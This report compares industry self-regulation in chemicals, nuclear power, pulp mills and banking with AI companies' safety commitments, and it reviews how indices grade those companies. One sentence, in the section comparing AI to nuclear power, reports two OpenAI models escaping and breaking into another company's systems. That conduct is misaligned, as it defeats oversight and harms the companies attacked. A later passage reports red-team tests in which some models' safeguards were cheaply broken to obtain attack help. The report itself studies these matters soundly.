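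The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989. Every member had to accept ten principles and over 100 management practices, grouped into six sets. The practices covered procedures but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, with no outside check required. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled no one in the programme's first decade.

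King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code had reduced pollution. They used the toxic releases that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what each facility would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry, and compared that with its actual emissions.

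The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. After 1990 they also improved more slowly, relative to similar facilities, than companies that stayed out. The difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so their study is weak evidence that membership did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The annual rate of reduction in total emissions also rose more among non-members after 1990, by about 11 percentage points compared with about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outsiders' attention towards the companies that had not joined.

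Anyone willing to do the work could look up a factory's emissions. But Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, set no limit on them, so nobody could use the figures to show that a company had broken the code. King and Lenox describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" that made companies look alike and gave them a defence if something went wrong. Their ten years of data support reading this as decoupling, where companies adopt a policy without changing what they do. A company that did little risked some embarrassment in front of other executives, who could not easily do more because antitrust law limits how far competitors can penalise each other.

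The study has limitations. Emissions are only one of the things the codes covered, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported more carefully. The industry later changed the programme. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme required outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that attributes a direct role in the reform to his research with Lenox.

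### Nuclear power: inspection with a regulator behind it

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year to inspect and grade its members' plants. Its inspection teams include staff from other utilities, who can recognise a badly run control room. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard account of what followed, takes its title from the utilities' belief that a serious accident at any one plant could ruin all of them. INPO still describes nuclear power as an industry where "the reputation of one affects the reputation of many".

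INPO applies some of its pressure in private. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* describes an annual conference with a closed session in which chief executives see a ranking from best performer to worst. Many of them also know INPO from the inside. At the time of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. An executive at the bottom of the ranking therefore faces peers who understand the problem and whose own plants it puts at risk.

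The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, could order a plant to shut down, a much stronger sanction than embarrassment. King and Lenox recount that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown after doing its own inspection. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". Insurers have also considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a bad inspection could cost a utility money even if the NRC did nothing.

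Rees judged INPO a success. King and Lenox accept this but note that its task was much easier, because the nuclear industry had fewer companies than chemicals and regulation limited competition. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a less careful rival, so there was little of the speed advantage that drives the race Han and colleagues describe. The evidence on INPO is also weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care, because all the nuclear utilities joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was tightening its own rules in the same years.

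New reactor companies may test the arrangement. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026), Place said INPO had had little communication with some of these companies, many of which are developing very small reactors. One of them could damage the whole industry's reputation even if its chief executive had never seen the ranking.

### Pulp mills: pressure from the neighbours

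Pulp mills show what outsiders can do without an industry code. The mills smell of sulphur, and bleaching pulp with chlorine leaves dioxin, a persistent poison, in the waste water. For *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003), Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton studied 14 mills with similar technology in British Columbia, Washington state, Georgia, Australia and New Zealand. They chose eight for their location alone and most of the rest for their good or mediocre reputations. They collected discharge figures for 1998 and 1999 and held about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others.

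The nine North American mills whose discharges could be compared with legal limits released on average 38% of the oxygen-depleting waste that their permits allowed, and 36% of the suspended solids. Some of the gap between discharges and limits was a safety margin, so that a breakdown would not put a mill in breach of its permit. The three mills that discharged the least oxygen-depleting waste released less than a quarter as much as the three that discharged the most, and which government regulated them explained little of the difference.

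Kagan and colleagues give more weight to managers' attitudes and to the "social licence", meaning how far local communities and the wider public accept what a company does. In a companion paper, *Social License and Environment Protection* (2002), Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton describe a mill that spent $13 million on odour control that no law required, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50. Staff at another company traced its change of attitude to the day Greenpeace activists climbed its office tower and hung a banner from it.

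Neighbours of pulp mills could smell violations and make them expensive for the company. In New Zealand, where the law let residents challenge a mill's permit, one mill faced 169 submissions. Opponents of another mill threatened to block its new waste dump, which would have forced it to pay to ship the waste elsewhere. Greenpeace organised a German boycott of chlorine-bleached paper, and some customers of Canadian mills began to demand chlorine-free pulp. Managers were often frank about their motives, and one senior official described the company's environmental policy as risk management. Much of this behaviour is therefore self-interest under pressure rather than a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because a mill in that position has reason to clean up regardless of what other mills do.

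The pressure also varied between mills. A mill on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of the downtown offices, performed far better than one in a remote company town under the same state laws. What customers would pay also limited what a mill could afford. The paper company Champion put $330 million into a mill in North Carolina and cut its chlorinated discharges far below what regulators later required. Pulp prices then fell, and in 1999 Champion sold the mill. The title of the same researchers' later study of trucking, *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009), suggests that pulp mills were a favourable case.

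### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance: when keeping the promise became the risk

Banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with United Nations backing. The alliance asked members to align their lending and investment with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). It closed less than a year after Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election.

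Goldman Sachs was the first big American bank to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA), on 6 December 2024. Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America left the same month, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025). Morgan Stanley followed on 2 January and JPMorgan on 7 January. Canada's six largest banks had left by the end of January, ESG Dive (2025) reported. The departures in December and January removed 22% of the members' total assets, according to ABN AMRO's *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks’ climate ambitions*.

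In April 2025 the Net-Zero Banking Alliance dropped its requirement that banks aim strictly to limit warming to 1.5°C, but members kept leaving. The Dutch bank Triodos left because the rules had become too weak, its chief economist explained in *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat* (Stegeman, 2025). HSBC, Barclays and UBS left over the summer. According to UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that hosted the alliance, it paused its activities on 27 August and asked members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance. It ceased operations on 3 October.

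This looks like the slide in the example of the five AI companies, where each departure weakens the others' reason to stay, but the banks may each have been responding to the same legal threat. *Goldman Sachs Quits Global Climate Coalition for Banks* (Jessop and Furness, 2024) reported that Republican politicians had suggested that membership could breach antitrust law. The threat applied to all the American banks at once, so they might have left together even if none of them cared what the others did. An unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Goldman Decides to Leave World's Top Climate Alliance for Banks* (2024) attributed Goldman's exit mainly to new European reporting rules.

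Share prices offer some evidence of the slide. Hartanto et al. examined 102 listed banks and found that leaving had no clear average effect on a bank's shares, but that several departures hurt the shares of banks that stayed. Investors apparently thought membership became more costly as the group shrank. The penalty usually falls on members that leave, but here it fell on those that stayed, which risked trouble with American politicians. Banks that left still faced criticism from campaigners.

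The banks may not have been giving up much. Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, found that banks with net-zero commitments neither cut lending to the sectors they had targeted nor financed more renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely to reduce emissions. An earlier version of the paper used administrative records of bank lending from 19 European countries and found that the largest banks, and those with the most exposure to polluting industries, were especially likely to join, much as the dirtier chemical companies had joined Responsible Care. Without such records, the public could see a bank's target and its departure, but not whether its loans had changed.

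Researchers who interviewed more than 80 executives and activists argue in Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* that the Net-Zero Banking Alliance never made much business sense and that the banks needed little pressure to leave. Investors seem to have taken the alliance seriously at first, though. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem found in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* that founding members' shares fell by about 2% on average when they joined.

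### Which of these industries does AI resemble?

| | Who can see a violation | Who can punish it | What a violator can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Emissions were public, but the code set no limits | The trade association, which expelled nobody | Standing among other executives |
| INPO | Visiting inspectors | Fellow executives, insurers and the regulator | Permission to run the plant |
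| Pulp mills | Neighbours, campaigners and regulators | The same groups, and customers | Permits, local goodwill and export sales |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Anyone could see a bank leave, but few could see its loans | Mainly campaigners | Very little |
| Frontier AI companies | Anyone can see a missing system card, but few can judge the testing | Staff, customers, and regulators in some places | Reputation and staff, and fines in Europe and California |

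Until 2025, the AI companies' voluntary commitments had most in common with Responsible Care. Companies wrote their own thresholds, reported on themselves and faced no formal penalty for falling short. Laws in Europe and California have since added the threat of government enforcement, though the regulator in Brussels is still weak. AI still has nothing like INPO's routine inspections by people from rival companies. King thinks that effective programmes need both outside pressure and impartial checks on compliance, and the AI companies have made more progress on outside pressure.

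Like the nuclear utilities, frontier AI companies are few, and the public may well blame all of them for one company's disaster. That gives each company a reason to worry about the others, but a weaker reason to be careful itself, because the whole industry often shares the harm from a failure, as Lenox (2004) argues in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. AI companies have not had an accident that changed the whole industry as Three Mile Island did. Perhaps the closest was in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped and broke into one other company's systems.

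Even a shared accident would probably not be enough to make voluntary safety norms effective. The Bhopal disaster was far deadlier than Three Mile Island, which caused no immediate deaths, yet the chemical industry responded with a weaker safety programme than the nuclear industry did. An accident can persuade companies to form an association, but someone still has to be able to inspect and penalise its members.

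Competition is the largest difference between the AI industry and nuclear power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists it among the factors that worsen every kind of AI risk.

Pulp mills' neighbours could smell the pollution, but AI companies also lack neighbours who can notice inadequate safety testing. People living beside a data centre can object to its noise or water use, but they cannot tell whether a model was properly tested for biological weapons risks. Dioxin is a closer comparison because nobody could smell it either. It became a scandal only once chemists could detect tiny amounts of it and the public already knew that it was poisonous. Better tests for dangerous AI abilities could have a similar effect, provided that people outside the companies can run them and enough of the public understands what a bad result means.

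If AI companies relied on each other to enforce a promise, they could face the same antitrust accusations as the banks did, for example if they agreed to delay a release together or to shun a company that refused. In the nuclear industry, INPO could leave the most severe punishment to the regulator, the NRC. A government can also turn against the precaution itself, in which case the companies that keep their promise need protection.

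Four cases are too few to establish which of these conditions matters most. INPO had few members, little competition, expert inspectors and a strong regulator, so it is unclear whether it would have worked if one of these had been missing. The studies also measured different things, from factory emissions to bank loans, and used different methods, including regressions and interviews. Researchers tend to write about programmes that were famous or failed in an interesting way, which leaves out norms that companies kept without attracting attention. Choosing other cases, such as the Challenger disaster and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, would shift the emphasis to pressure inside a single organisation, which peers at other companies may never see.

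## How are AI safety norms measured, and what do the measurements show?

By Bicchieri's definition, a safety norm depends on what people at AI companies expect of each other, so the direct way to measure one is to ask them. Almost all the existing evidence instead comes from researchers who grade what companies publish.

### Asking companies about each other

For a single practice, such as publishing a system card with every new model, a survey of executives would need four questions:

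- Empirical expectation: How many of your rivals publish a system card with every new model?
- Normative expectation: How many of the people in charge at those rivals would say that companies ought to?
- Personal opinion: Do you think companies ought to?
- Conditional preference: Would your company go on publishing if two of its rivals stopped?

The question about stopping would identify a company like C in the earlier example, which publishes regardless of what its rivals do. The survey needs a separate question about personal opinion because people often misjudge how far others share their views.

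In 1993, Prentice and Miller found this kind of misjudgement in surveys about drinking at Princeton University. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs classic studies so AI agents can stand in for the participants, summarises the results. In one survey, 132 students rated how comfortable they were with campus drinking and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On average, they rated themselves less comfortable than the average student, which can't be true of students in general. The misjudgement was associated with doing less about the issue and feeling more alienated.

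AI executives could be making the same mistake. Each might privately want to keep publishing system cards but believe the others see them as a nuisance, and the practice could then collapse even though nearly everyone supported it. Askell and colleagues recommended correcting false beliefs about rivals, and a published survey would be one way to do that.

People may also judge their own conduct more kindly than their peers'. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), a survey of researchers, found that they trusted themselves to use language models for limited tasks but worried about what other researchers were doing with them. An AI company's account of its own testing is therefore a poor guide to what it believes about its rivals' testing.

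Nobody appears to have published a survey of this kind at frontier AI companies. So few people decide when a frontier model is ready that their answers would be hard to keep anonymous, and an executive has little reason to admit that the company would stop testing if its rivals did. Less senior staff have been surveyed, but about their own conduct. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), about 80% of the product managers surveyed said they had adopted at least one responsible AI practice, though only 14.2% had done adversarial testing or red-teaming.

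### What experts thought companies should do

The closest thing to a direct measure is a survey from April and May 2023, now more than three years old. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports responses from 51 of the 92 experts invited, including 25 people at AI labs. The survey ran a few months before Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It listed 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Respondents rated each practice from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

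On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed that companies should follow each practice. Agreement was 98% for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits of models, safety restrictions on use, and red-teaming. A statement that companies should pause development if they detect dangerous capabilities scored 1.6.

Support was weakest for practices that involve rival companies. Telling other labs before releasing a powerful model scored 0.4. Scrutiny of one lab by another, a kind of peer inspection that nuclear utilities rely on, scored 0.7. Respondents from AI labs supported this scrutiny more (1.2) than those from universities (0.3) or civil society (0.2), but with so few people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant.

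Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. People can easily agree that companies should have third-party audits when the question leaves out who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and what happens if the model fails. The sample was also limited to people whom the researchers already regarded as experts in AI safety and governance and who chose to reply.

The survey measured personal opinions, not beliefs about what rivals did or approved of. Publishing the results may still have affected normative expectations, since any executive who read them learned that staff at other labs thought these practices were right.

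Later surveys have asked experts different questions. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts which safeguards would work, and even the lowest-rated measures got at least 91% for technical feasibility. This makes it harder for a company to claim that a safeguard is impossible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which risks matter most.

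### The AI Safety Index

The best-known grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. The Summer 2026 edition assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey.

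Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is worth 4, a B 3 and so on), averaged them within each of the six areas, and then averaged the areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, and Meta got a D+ with 1.32. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. Three companies failed: xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

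The evidence behind the grades is more useful for studying norms than the grades are, because it shows how far each practice has spread. Five of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published a safety framework. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the index assessed. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

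Four of the five companies that answered the survey said they had commissioned outside tests before release; the fifth, Z.ai, said it had not. The reviewers doubted how independent the testers were. Google DeepMind pays its testers, but says payment never depends on their conclusions. OpenAI named only three of its testers as having no financial ties to it: the American and British government institutes and the research organisation METR. OpenAI also said that its outside tests finished only after many of its own staff were already using the model, which outsiders would probably not have learned without the survey.

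### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores 16 companies on their commitments, using what they had published by the end of 2024. Seven of the companies signed in July 2023, and the other nine had joined by July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

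The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, did worst with 13%. The weakest area was protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it without its safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero there and the average was 17%. (The results section gives the average as 22.9%, but it can't be that high if 11 companies scored zero and, as the same section reports, none got full marks.)

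The companies had promised to protect their model weights, but not to publish how they did it. A zero may mean that a company was careless or that it withheld details to avoid helping thieves. High scores can mislead too. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images passed automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they also had a commercial reason to do so, because these reports advertise their products.

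One pattern looks like a norm. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that meet regularly to discuss safety may come to expect more of each other. But the six include the largest developers, which have more staff to document what they do. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the companies signed their promises, so they could not tell whether signing had changed what any company did.

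### What the safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 safety frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, and Cohere had the lowest score, 8%.

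These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding. It is fairer to compare companies with what their rivals have already promised. A company that adopted the best provision on each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that much of the shortfall isn't due to impossible demands.

The frameworks were weakest on basic questions. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Measuring risk this way suggests that a company's caution depends on what its rivals do, and is probably as close as a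 company comes to stating a conditional preference in a public document.

Some frameworks changed while the researchers were scoring them, so the researchers had to revise the scores. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results.

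Google DeepMind's case is less clear. Stelling and colleagues marked its framework down for leaving so much to the company's discretion. The Future of Life Institute credits a revised version with covering more risks, including manipulation and the use of models inside the company. But it also counts Google DeepMind among four companies that have retreated from promises to pause. A revision can improve one part of a framework and weaken another. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards unless it lists its changes and explains them.

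SaferAI's published scores also date quickly. The study assessed a version of Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University researchers, measures how open AI companies are in general, including about training data, computing power and economic effects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

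Part of the 18-point fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy, and scored companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. Companies have probably become less open as well, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the leading labs are disclosing less. But because the index changed, the 18-point fall doesn't measure how much less open companies have become.

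The spread between companies is more informative than the average. The 13 companies fall into three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top (Stanford University, 2025). Stanford HAI concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much the company chooses to prioritise it, and much less on industry-wide incentives. If all 13 companies shared a strong norm of general openness, their scores should be closer together. Narrower norms could still exist, for instance about publishing safety tests, but an average over 100 indicators would hide them.

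### Do the measures agree?

Five of the companies in the AI Safety Index also appear in the White House study, SaferAI's ratings or both:

| Company | AI Safety Index, 2026 (A = 4) | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 83% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 77% (Google) | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 67% | 21% |
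| xAI | 0.65 | Not scored | 16% |

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places in every column. Eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere, appear in both the White House study and SaferAI's ratings. The correlation between the two rankings of those eight is about 0.86 (1 would mean identical order), which is high for studies designed to measure different things.

The scorecards differ mainly on Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scores Meta one point higher because Meta's framework has more detail on how a model might contribute to a catastrophe and on monitoring models after release. That gap is too small to mean much when the scores depend on judgement. AI Lab Watch, an older scorecard that covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

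The agreement is less reassuring because all three measures give companies credit for documentation. A large company with a policy team will tend to score well on each of them, whatever its engineers do. The measures also share material. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks, although its own reviewers decided the grades.

The transparency index shows that a developer can be much stronger on openness than on safety, or the reverse. In the first edition, reported by Fortune (2023), Hugging Face's model BLOOMZ scored 53, one point below the top score, but got 0% in the categories for risks and for measures to reduce them. Anthropic, which now leads the AI Safety Index, scored 36.

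### Documents and behaviour

Attacking a company's models is a better check on its safeguards than comparing documents. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. Getting such help from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or xAI's Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 for each model.

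Anthropic and OpenAI again did best, so the grades probably reflect a real difference between companies. Google's result doesn't fit its grade as well. The AI Safety Index gives Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, and gives xAI a D−. Based on those grades, Gemini's safeguards should have been far harder to break than Grok's. However, a company can assess a risk carefully and still fail to guard against it, and four models are a small sample.

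The index includes some evidence of behaviour, mainly benchmark results and a record of serious incidents. For the rest, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues point out that a careful company may be underrated because it publishes little, while a careless one may be overrated because it promises a great deal. Their method also credits a company for having a threshold, even one too high to catch anything. Stanford HAI says independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

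Responsible Care had the same weakness, and King and Lenox could look beyond the chemical companies' own reports only because the government collected emissions figures. There is no equally complete data on AI companies, but tests like FAR.AI's are a start.

### Who decides the marks?

The Future of Life Institute let each reviewer decide how much weight to give the indicators within an area, and it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether seven experts agreed on a C or split between a B and a D. The six areas count equally in the final score, although existential safety (keeping control of AI systems at least as capable as people) has four indicators and information sharing has ten.

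Small changes in the grades from one edition to the next mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C in the summer edition, but its summer score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+. Between editions, the institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military work, and a new reviewer joined the panel.

In February 2026 the institute that publishes the index started a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Two of the index's ten indicators on sharing information reward a company for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute lists among its projects. The statement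 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and a company could reject such a ban and still be careful.

These commitments probably affect how high the grades are more than how the companies rank. Grades are lowest in existential safety, where the best is a D+. Leaving that area out would raise the leaders' scores but keep Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the same order. Wang and colleagues ranked these four companies in nearly the same order using yes-or-no questions. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that no company deserves better than a C+.

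Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Its business customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to add. Mistral also argues that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

Mistral's objection is fair for some indicators. One measures whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is nearly impossible once the weights are public. But Mistral also had no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy, and neither requires keeping weights secret. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and both got a C− for current harms, while Mistral got an F.

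Open models have also done badly in tests of their behaviour. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst in a December 2026 comparison of how models act as autonomous agents. Mistral could reply that its customers add their own controls before deploying a model, and neither the index nor a test of the bare model would count those controls.

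### What experts approve of and what companies do

Setting the 2023 survey beside the later grades gives a rough idea of where approval and practice diverge:

| Practice | Expert support in 2023 (−2 to 2) | Later finding | Source of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Five of nine companies gave reviewers little or nothing to assess | Future of Life Institute |
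| Third-party audits of models | 1.8 | Almost no company had a genuinely independent review | Future of Life Institute |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 1.5 | Eight of 16 companies scored zero | Wang and colleagues |
| A chief risk officer | 1.4 | One of 12 frameworks described a similar role in detail | Stelling and colleagues |
| An internal audit team | 1.3 | Seven of 12 frameworks did not mention internal audit | Stelling and colleagues |

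Testing for dangerous capabilities comes closest to a working norm, at least among the leading American companies, because experts approve of it and those companies visibly do it. Experts approve of independent audits almost as much, but such audits are very rare in practice.

Audits might already be a norm in Bicchieri's sense, even though nobody yet follows it. If so, a public promise by two or three companies could be enough to start the practice. Or the experts may have approved of audits because they wouldn't have to pay for them, while the executives who would have to pay never shared their view. The existing data can't show which explanation is right, but a survey that asked executives about their rivals could.

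### Does grading change what companies do?

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create reputational pressure. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", citing the participation of more than half the companies. He said there had been little or no interest early on.

Participation in the index's survey had stopped growing by summer 2026, when five of nine companies answered. Five of eight had answered the previous winter, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). xAI, which had answered before, did not answer that summer. Answering is one of the index's indicators, so a company can improve its grade a little by filling in the form. Answering shows that companies care about the index, which is some evidence of a reputational sanction, but it doesn't show that any of them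 tested a model more carefully.

Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is more promising, because the reviewers found that it had run more evaluations and published a more detailed framework. But European and American legal deadlines were approaching, and Meta may have been preparing for those.

The transparency index is a slightly better test. When it began in 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped the scores would motivate companies to improve. The average score rose from 37 that year to 58 the next on the same indicators. Grading may well have prompted some of the added disclosure. The 2025 index used harder indicators, so it is difficult to tell how much of the gain lasted.

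None of these studies has a comparison group. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside Responsible Care with companies outside it, but the indices grade nearly every important AI developer. Researchers could instead compare practices that an index grades with similar ones it leaves out. If companies improved only on the graded practices, the index probably caused the improvement, though the companies might only be learning how to score well.

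Grades may also influence companies indirectly, by giving other people evidence to use in pressing them to change. Wang and colleagues describe a study of an older index that scores technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The study, which drew on interviews with companies and civil society groups, found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. An AI company may likewise find a poor grade harder to ignore when an employee, a customer or a legislator quotes it.

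Stelling and colleagues give higher marks to safety frameworks that make firm, specific promises, but the law may now discourage companies from making them. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that fears the fine more than a low score has a reason to keep its promises vague.

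## Do investors reward or penalise caution?

Investors could enforce a safety norm far more forcefully than California can. The state's fine of up to $1 million would matter little to a company worth $1 trillion, whereas a 1% fall in its share price would cost the owners $10 billion. Investors can vote at the annual meeting, press executives in private, offer less for the shares or refuse to buy them. They could use the same powers to punish a company for being too slow.

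### Votes on AI

Shareholders in a listed American company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore even one that passes, but directors don't like losing these votes.

In *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, Mishra presents research by ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Shareholders asked companies about AI's effects on child safety, misinformation, personal data, jobs and weapons, and about the energy and water that data centres use. In 2025 far fewer environmental and social proposals reached a vote overall, but the number related to AI did not fall.

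Shareholder support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta has been low and falling. The proposals won an average of 21.4% of the vote in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis. The number of these proposals reached double digits for the first time in 2026. Outside these three companies, most of the recent AI proposals went to other technology companies, including IBM and Apple.

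The fall doesn't necessarily mean that investors care less about AI. More of the proposals were about the environment, and support for environmental and social proposals has been falling overall. At technology companies, that support averaged 13% in 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). Some investors may also have agreed with a proposal's aim but disliked its remedy. Only 3.7% of votes at Alphabet backed making the board's audit committee responsible for AI, and Glass Lewis suggests that shareholders may have thought such committees already had too much to do.

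The votes also cover little of what people in this field mean by safety. The most popular AI proposal of 2026, which won 18.4% of the vote at Amazon, was about how data centres would affect the company's emissions targets. None of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet was about how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities.

Shareholders may find it harder to get proposals onto the ballot. In 2025 Amazon asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to let it leave out twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. The SEC stopped reviewing such requests for the 2026 season, and none of the seven proposals Amazon wanted to leave out reached the ballot. Cooley reports that the SEC now plans to propose scrapping Rule 14a-8, which governs when a company must put a shareholder proposal to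 a vote.

### Recounting a vote at Alphabet

Many technology companies have dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per share than other investors. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Class B makes up 6.9% of the shares but 58.9% of the votes, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes.

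In June 2026, Alphabet's shareholders voted on whether the company should report on how it oversees the data used to train its AI. Of the 12,370 million votes cast, 1,511 million (12.2%) were in favour (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, 2026).

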